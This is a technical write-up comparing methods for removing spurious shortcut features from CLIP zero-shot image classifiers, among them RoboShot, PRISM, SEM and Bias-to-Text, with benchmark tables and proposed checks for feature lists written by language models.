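RoboShot made the classifier much less accurate on BAR and BFFHQ. On BAR, which has six action classes, overall accuracy fell from 96.49% to 24.08%, not far above random guessing. On BFFHQ, where the task is to classify people by age and the shortcut is gender, accuracy on the worst group fell from 37.6% to 2.8%. *PRISM* raised accuracy on the same group to 87.6%.

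A bad list may seem the obvious explanation for RoboShot's failures, but the trained head makes it doubtful that RoboShot had deleted the core features. The percentages after the dataset names are the share of training pictures in which the shortcut fails, and the other figures are worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | No correction | RoboShot | PRISM-mini | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, 1% | 70.42% | 54.90% | 57.75% | 81.69% |
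| BAR, 5% | 78.87% | 63.40% | 61.97% | 83.10% |
| BFFHQ, 0.5% | 78.00% | 56.00% | 57.20% | 83.20% |
| BFFHQ, 5% | 92.00% | 88.40% | 88.80% | 92.80% |
| Waterbirds, 5% | 73.67% | 63.60% | 70.64% | 64.79% |

A head trained on RoboShot's embeddings for BAR reached 92.1% overall accuracy even when the shortcut failed in only 1% of the training pictures. So the embeddings must still have contained most of the information about the actions, although the zero-shot rule could no longer use it.

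Boosting can cause this kind of failure. Removal deletes a component permanently, whereas boosting only stretches the embedding, which a trained head can offset by giving the stretched directions less weight. If Mertia and colleagues ran RoboShot without QR decomposition, repeated boosting could explain the result on BAR, since omitting that step made accuracy collapse on VLCS and PACS. Separate results for removal and boosting would help settle the question, but their preprint doesn't give them.

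BFFHQ has only two classes, so repeated boosting is a less likely cause there. A classifier that gave nearly everyone the same age would get roughly the observed accuracies of 47.9% overall and 2.8% on the worst group, if both ages are about equally common in the test set. Removing a direction can shift the scores of all pictures towards one class, and a trained head would correct such a shift. With the head, and with 5% of the training pictures not following the shortcut, RoboShot's overall accuracy was 95.7%, close to the 96.4% without correction.

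PRISM-mini's results on BAR show that projecting out a direction can remove information that a trained head uses, even when the zero-shot class prompts don't use it. The projection left both zero-shot accuracies unchanged but lowered the trained head's worst-group accuracy by 12.7 points when the shortcut failed in 1% of the training pictures.

*PRISM* and PRISM-mini start from the same kind of harmful list, so their large difference on BFFHQ (87.6% and 39.2%) probably comes from how they use the list. With a trained head, PRISM-mini lowered worst-group accuracy on all four datasets and at every share of exceptions that the preprint tested. *PRISM* raised it on BAR and BFFHQ but lowered it on UrbanCars and Waterbirds.

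The Waterbirds results also weaken the link between harm and a wrong list. A language model is very unlikely to leave water and land off its list for this dataset, and all three methods improved accuracy on the worst group under the zero-shot rule. With the trained head, all three lowered it, so a loss with a trained head is not evidence that the list was wrong. The size of the zero-shot gain is also uncertain. *PRISM* gained 28.3 points here, compared with 47.8 in its own paper, though the preprint used a version of CLIP that takes larger images.

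Only *PRISM* and PRISM-mini received the expert list, and only on UrbanCars. Without either the original lists or a test of RoboShot with an expert list, we can't tell how much of the damage RoboShot did on BAR and BFFHQ came from wrong entries and how much from the way it applied them.

### One dataset, five models

*SAGE* provides a separate set of zero-shot results for RoboShot, also from researchers with a competing method. They tested five models on Waterbirds, CelebA, PACS and VLCS. RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy in 16 of the 20 cases and lowered it in four, so severe failures like those on BAR and BFFHQ are not typical of the datasets on which Adila and colleagues developed it. On Waterbirds the results were mixed:

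| Model | Worst group, before → after RoboShot | Average, before → after RoboShot |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 41.0% → 27.6% | 88.7% → 72.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.5% → 39.3% | 80.4% → 74.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.6% → 48.1% | 88.6% → 79.8% |
| ALIGN | 50.0% → 38.3% | 72.3% → 52.6% |
| AltCLIP | 37.2% → 54.2% | 90.3% → 78.5% |

Every row uses the same dataset with the same shortcut, and the question put to the language model doesn't depend on which model will classify the pictures. If the researchers used one pair of lists throughout, the same entries improved three models and made two worse. An entry that names the right shortcut can still give a bad direction in a particular text encoder. This is also the most likely explanation for ALIGN, since its worst-group accuracy fell by about as much in the RoboShot paper.

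The lists may have affected the result for CLIP ViT-B/32. Its uncorrected worst-group accuracy is almost the same as in the RoboShot paper (27.5% and 27.9%), which suggests a very similar set-up, but RoboShot gained only 11.8 points here, compared with 26.5 in the original. The language model could have caused this difference by answering the same question differently. On ViT-L/14, the gain was slightly larger than in the original.

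## Checking a list before using it, and doing without one

The same lists can help one model and harm another, so a user has to check them with the model that will classify the pictures. Some checks need only the texts, and others need pictures or labels.

### Checks that need only text

Let v₁, …, v_S be the harmful directions after QR, and let u be a helpful direction of length one. The share of u that lies in the harmful subspace is

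$$\text{overlap}(u) = \sum_{s=1}^{S}(u\cdot v_s)^2$$

Removing the harmful directions leaves u unchanged if its overlap with them is zero, and deletes it if the overlap is one, so there is nothing left to boost. In 512 dimensions, a random direction would have an average overlap of 0.02 with ten harmful directions. Text directions aren't random, so it's better to compare u's overlap with that of directions from a few irrelevant pairs, such as "morning" and "evening". There is no established threshold for a safe overlap.

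This check catches a feature that appears on both lists, and it might have flagged ALIGN's failure on Waterbirds in advance. But it can't show that either list is right. For example, the directions for weather and time of day may hardly overlap, even if neither has anything to do with the classes.

A user can also compare each harmful direction v with the difference between the class prompts:

$$\rho = \frac{v\cdot(c^1-c^0)}{\|c^1-c^0\|}$$

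Removing v reduces the squared length of that difference by a fraction ρ². If ρ is zero in a two-class task, removal changes no predictions, so the entry is harmless but useless. If ρ is close to 1 or −1, removal leaves almost nothing to tell the classes apart. This might well happen on UrbanCars, where the class names resemble the background names.

Values in between are ambiguous. In the toy example of the landbird over water, ρ is 0.46 for the water direction and −0.77 for the core direction. Removing either would change predictions, but only the water direction should be removed. The check can therefore be used to reject an entry, but not to confirm one.

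Some features, such as a chest drain, have no natural opposite. *CUBIC* (2025), a method for finding the concepts that bias a classifier, suggests a way to handle them. It measures how a concept shifts the embedding of a broad label that fits every picture, and compares this shift with the direction perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary. For a two-class zero-shot classifier, that direction is the class difference, c¹ − c⁰. A user could therefore subtract the embedding of "a chest X-ray" from that of "a chest X-ray with a chest drain" and compare the result with c¹ − c⁰.

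Checking how similar a corrected prompt is to its original can be misleading. In *SEM*, Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) projected gender out of prompts for 100 professions, such as "a photo of a female doctor", and found that the average similarity to the original neutral prompt was only 0.415. They interpret this as a sign that the projection damaged information about the profession. But projecting out whole phrases can lower this similarity without changing which class scores highest, so it is better to check the difference between the class prompts.

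None of these checks shows whether a direction made from text also works on photographs. Testing that takes pictures.

### Checks with unlabelled pictures

A user can check whether a listed feature varies in the pictures by computing x·v for every picture and looking at the 20 with the highest values and the 20 with the lowest. If v is "water background" minus "land background", the highest should show water and the lowest should show land. If the highest instead show ducks and the lowest show finches, on all kinds of background, v is capturing the type of bird.

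When nearly all the ducks are on water, only the exceptions can distinguish the two cases. A small feature that CLIP doesn't detect, such as a hospital marker, will also seem not to vary. An object detector or a captioning model provides another check that doesn't depend on this text direction.

The user can then remove v and count how many predictions change. Removing v can move each prediction in only one direction. If c¹ is the waterbird prompt and v·(c¹ − c⁰) is positive, every picture with a positive x·v moves towards "landbird", and every one with a negative x·v moves towards "waterbird".

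The following numbers are invented to show how to read the result. Suppose that a user has 1,000 unlabelled pictures of birds and tries two corrections, plain removal and a version that first subtracts the mean of x·v:

| Correction | Pictures moved towards landbird / waterbird | Predictions changed to landbird | Predictions changed to waterbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 940 / 60 | 118 | 2 |
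| Removal after subtracting the mean | 490 / 510 | 46 | 38 |

Plain removal mostly shifts the whole collection towards "landbird", because of the component that all image embeddings share. Subtracting the mean removes this shift. Of the remaining 84 changes, some are towards "landbird" and others towards "waterbird", as expected if the correction acts on the background.

The number of changed predictions also limits how much the correction can change accuracy. If 84 of 1,000 predictions change, average accuracy can't rise or fall by more than 8.4 points. Accuracy on a small group could change much more. If the worst group has 100 pictures, all 84 changes could be in it, moving its accuracy by up to 84 points. If only three predictions change, even that group can't gain or lose more than three points, and the user can drop the entry without further work.

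The number of changed predictions doesn't show whether the changes are improvements, but the user can find out by labeling only the pictures whose predictions changed. In a two-class task, each change either corrects an error or creates one. If 84 of 1,000 predictions change, and 60 of those are corrections and 24 are new errors, average accuracy rises by (60 − 24)/1,000, or 3.6 percentage points.

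### Checks with a small labelled set

A user who has labels for both the class and the shortcut can compare worst-group accuracy with removal only, boosting only, both, and neither. This is the only check here that directly tests whether the lists help the group the classifier gets wrong most often.

A hundred random pictures, the number Adila and colleagues used for their trained method, may not be enough, though. A sample of that size from the Waterbirds test set would have about 11 pictures from the smallest group, so each one would change that group's accuracy by about nine percentage points. A sample from CelebA would contain about one blond man. It's better to choose pictures so that every group has, say, 25. CLIP's guesses about background or gender can help find these pictures, as long as a person confirms the labels.

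Even with 25 pictures per group, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of ten points. A sample that size is enough to detect a gain as large as CLIP ViT-B-32's 26.5 points on Waterbirds, but not the one-point difference between removal alone and both steps for the same model on CelebA. A small set can show whether to use the lists, but often not which version is best. The best of four scores also tends to be a little too high by chance, so the user should measure the chosen version again on other pictures.

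The comparison covers only the groups that someone thought to label. If the list names the background and the user labels only backgrounds, a second shortcut can go unnoticed because it is in neither the list nor the labels.

### Getting the features from the classifier's mistakes

In Bias-to-Text, the method that Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, propose, the candidate features come from pictures that the classifier got wrong. A captioning model describes those pictures, and a program extracts the most typical keywords for each class. CLIP then scores each keyword a by comparing its average similarity to the wrongly and correctly classified pictures of that class:

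$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

For the waterbird class, "bamboo" scored 2.85 (apparently with the similarities multiplied by 100), while "bird" scored −0.09. These scores come from a network trained on Waterbirds, for which a bamboo forest is an unusual place to see a waterbird. The keywords therefore describe circumstances in which the classifier fails, the opposite of those it associates with the class. Among the waterbird keywords, the score correlated at −0.95 with accuracy on matching pictures.

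The same score can test a language model's list. The user computes s(a) for every entry, drops those near zero and uses captions to look for missing ones. Kim and colleagues have some evidence that this selection matters for zero-shot classification. They added keywords to CLIP's class prompts, as in "a photo of a waterbird in the forest", and averaged the embeddings over the keywords:

| Words added to the class prompts | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
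|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 72.7% | 76.2% | 85.2% |
| Names of the known groups | 53.7% | 78.0% | 76.7% | 87.0% |
| Keywords with positive scores | 61.7% | 76.9% | 80.0% | 87.2% |
| Keywords with negative scores | 45.4% | 70.8% | 72.9% | 88.0% |

Keywords with positive scores helped the worst group, and those with negative scores harmed it. The positive keywords also did better than broad group names such as "water". This experiment didn't remove or boost any features, so it is better evidence for the choice of keywords than for using them in RoboShot.

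Some keywords would be hard to guess from class names. A classifier trained on ImageNet failed on wardrobes in photographs from low-income countries, and the keyword was "cave", because the wardrobes often stood in dark rooms. Other keywords don't name a shortcut. "Bee" came up for the class "fly" because some pictures labelled as flies showed bees. Kim and colleagues therefore leave the final judgement to people.

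The method needs class labels to identify the classifier's mistakes. It also needs a captioning model that can describe the pictures, and captioning models may not work for medical or satellite images. All five captioning models in the comparison found "man" for CelebA and "forest" and "beach" for Waterbirds, but only one found "lake". The fastest took 0.13 seconds per picture and the slowest 1.90, so captioning 1,000 misclassified pictures would take between about two minutes and half an hour.

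Several newer methods look for shortcuts with less guidance or test them more actively:

- *ConceptScope* (2025) trains a network to split CLIP's image embeddings into 32,768 separate features, which then describe the biases of a dataset. Training used ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures for five passes. At the reported 0.79 seconds per batch of 64, this takes about 22 hours.
- *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) has a model write several hypotheses about what a classifier relies on and test them in experiments. Its instructions allow a conclusion only after several experiments support it.
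- Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, detect unknown biases and then edit pictures to break the usual pairing of class and shortcut. They use the edited pictures to reduce bias in the dataset, but such pictures could also test a list entry. If changing only the background changes the prediction, the classifier depends on the background.

### Damping features that aren't specific to the class

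Guimard and colleagues designed SEM (Sparse Embedding Modulation) to work with or without a named shortcut. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an embedding into the activations of many units, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from these activations. They hope each unit mixes fewer concepts than a direction in CLIP's ordinary embedding space does.

One test of how well the sparse units separate concepts used sentences about professions and gender. A simple classifier learned to recognise the profession, and a second classifier predicted gender from the first one's scores alone. With CLIP ViT-B/16, the second classifier was right 92.3% of the time when the profession scores came from ordinary embeddings and 80.0% when they came from the sparse units. The sparse units therefore separate profession from gender better than ordinary embeddings do, but far from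 completely.

The version without a named shortcut, SEMᵢ, edits only the class prompts:

1. A language model writes ten paraphrases of each class prompt. For each of the 16,384 units, SEMᵢ takes the median activation mⱼ over the paraphrases.
2. It compares mⱼ with the unit's activations on 328 neutral captions about all kinds of scenes, objects and animals. Sⱼ is the share of captions on which the unit is less active than mⱼ.
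3. It replaces the unit's activation with Sⱼ²mⱼ + (1 − Sⱼ²)nⱼ, where nⱼ is the unit's median activation on the neutral captions.
4. The autoencoder turns the new activations back into an embedding, which replaces the class prompt's embedding.

If a unit's neutral median is zero, its activation for "waterbird" is reduced from 0.8 to 0.65 when Sⱼ is 0.9, and to 0.29 when Sⱼ is 0.6. Units that respond to many subjects therefore lose most of their influence.

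This rule doesn't obviously target the shortcut in Waterbirds. A unit for water should respond to "waterbird" and to only a small share of the neutral captions. If it is less active on 90% of those captions than on "waterbird", it keeps 81% of its activation. One of Guimard and colleagues' example paraphrases mentions "a bird that lives on land", which adds the background to the class prompt.

SEMᵢ still raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with all four versions of CLIP, by more than RoboShot did in the same tests. The table combines results from the main paper with those in the supplement to *SEM* (2026):

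| CLIP version | Waterbirds: none / RoboShot / SEMᵢ | CelebA: none / RoboShot / SEMᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 25.0% / 26.2% / 49.6% | 61.2% / 69.3% / 61.0% |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | 39.6% / 48.5% / 52.3% | 78.0% / 81.2% / 74.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 39.4% / 45.8% / 55.7% | 76.8% / 80.6% / 79.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 49.9% / 45.0% / 58.1% | 50.2% / 59.6% / 75.8% |

On CelebA, SEMᵢ didn't help either of the ViT models, and RoboShot did better with three of the four versions. With ViT-L/14, SEMᵢ also lowered average accuracy from 86.9% to 79.1%.

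The ablations leave the reason for the gains unclear. Without damping, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was lower than with no correction, so damping matters. But taking the median of the paraphrases' ordinary embeddings gave 56.3% with ViT-B/16, which is better than the full method, and only 40.0% with ViT-L/14. A user without an autoencoder could try the median, though these results give little reason to rely on it.

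Mertia and colleagues retested SEMᵢ under the zero-shot rule. Its worst joint accuracy on UrbanCars was 61.29%, about twice what *PRISM* achieved with an expert list. On BFFHQ, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.6% to 88.4%, but on BAR it fell from 74.65% to 66.20%. Leaving out the list avoids wrong entries but doesn't guarantee that the correction helps.

Someone with a reliable list might still do better to use it in SEM than to ignore it. Another version of SEM uses captions describing each value of the shortcut to find the units to weaken. With ViT-L/14, its worst-group accuracy was 63.1% on Waterbirds and 82.4% on CelebA, both higher than SEMᵢ's. This version also strengthens class-specific units. When Guimard and colleagues left that part out, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ViT-B/16 fell from 43.3% to 8.1%.

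### Pushing apart similar pictures of different classes

Mertia and colleagues find the shortcut without using text. They start from a biased training set, in which most urban cars appear in cities and most country cars in the countryside. If an urban car and a country car have the same background, one of them must be an exception. CLIP tends to place such pictures close together because their backgrounds match.

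The method looks for these pairs by comparing the embeddings of training pictures from different classes and selecting the pairs whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. On UrbanCars, this gave 986 of 16 million possible pairs:

| What the two pictures share | All pairs of different classes | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut | 81.9% | 5.2% |
| Background only | 8.6% | 35.2% |
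| Object only | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Both | 0.9% | 47.6% |

Of the selected pairs, 94.8% share at least one shortcut, compared with 18.1% of all pairs. Mertia and colleagues used the shortcut labels only to measure these percentages.

They then learn a matrix W that replaces each picture's embedding x with Wx, scaled to length one. Let P be the selected pairs and Q a set of dissimilar pairs from the same class. If sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of pictures i and j after the change, the loss is

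$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\max(0,\,s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}}) \;+\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in Q}\max(0,\,m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij})$$

The sum over P pushes apart similar pictures of different classes, and the sum over Q pulls together dissimilar pictures of the same class. Each pair stops contributing once it reaches its margin. In a single run on UrbanCars, worst joint accuracy was 83.87% with both sums, 48.39% with only the sum over P and 6.45% with only the sum over Q.

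These are the worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs for the new method. The percentages after the dataset names are the share of exceptions in the training set:

| Dataset | Zero-shot rule, before → after | Trained head, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars, worst joint | 0.00% → 81.18% | 38.71% → 81.18% |
| BAR, 1% | 74.65% → 87.79% | 70.42% → 83.10% |
| BFFHQ, 0.5% | 37.60% → 88.00% | 78.00% → 84.00% |
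| BFFHQ, 5% | 37.60% → 95.47% | 92.00% → 95.87% |
| Waterbirds, 5% | 39.60% → 81.95% | 73.67% → 80.01% |

The method needs a class label for every training picture, so it isn't zero-shot like RoboShot or SEM, even when the final prediction uses class prompts. The trained-head column gives the fair comparison, because the classifier there gets the class labels both before and after the correction. In that column, the correction adds 42 points on UrbanCars and between 4 and 13 points on the other datasets.

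One number in the preprint's supplement casts some doubt on the zero-shot result for UrbanCars. A single run with balanced classes had a worst joint accuracy of 66.13%, whereas the main result of 81.18% has a standard deviation of only 2.28 points. Different settings may explain the gap, but the preprint doesn't mention it.

The idea also depends on the training set containing exceptions, meaning cars whose background doesn't match their class. If every urban car were in a city and every country car in the countryside, no pair from different classes could share a background, and the most similar pairs would be cars that really look alike. The 94.8% figure comes from one dataset, and a user can't compute it for another without shortcut labels. But the user could look at a few dozen selected pairs to see whether they mostly share a background. The user could then also name the shortcut, which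 the method itself doesn't do.

### What each approach requires

| Approach | Labels | Pictures | Use of a language model | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of text directions | None | None | Writes the lists | A few text embeddings |
| Counting changed predictions | None, or only for the changed ones | Unlabelled | Writes the lists | One embedding per picture |
| Comparing removal, boosting, both and neither | Class and shortcut, for a small set | The same small set | Writes the lists | One embedding per picture |
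| Bias-to-Text | Class | Enough to include many mistakes | None; a captioning model describes pictures | 0.13 to 1.90 seconds per caption |
| SEMᵢ | None | None | Writes paraphrases and neutral captions | About 1.5 hours of training on one A100 GPU, once per CLIP version |
| Pushing pairs apart | Class, for the whole training set | The training set | None | Comparing all pairs, then training a matrix of 590,000 numbers |

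Comparing all pairs is fast for the roughly 8,000 pictures implied by 16 million pairs, but 100 times as many pictures would mean 10,000 times as many pairs.

SEMᵢ is the natural alternative for a user who has no labels and doubts the list. The user can run both corrections on the same unlabelled pictures and label only those for which the two give different predictions.

Someone with class labels for a whole training set can use stronger methods. Kim and colleagues had CLIP guess each training picture's background from the Bias-to-Text keywords, then trained a network to do well on its worst group. The network reached 90.7% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, about the same as one trained with the true background labels (89.9%).

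Changing the image encoder may help as much as correcting CLIP. Mertia and colleagues trained a head on embeddings from DINOv3, a model trained without text, and got a worst joint accuracy of 80.65% on UrbanCars with no correction. Adding their method raised this to 83.87%, or two more correct predictions if the group has 62 pictures.
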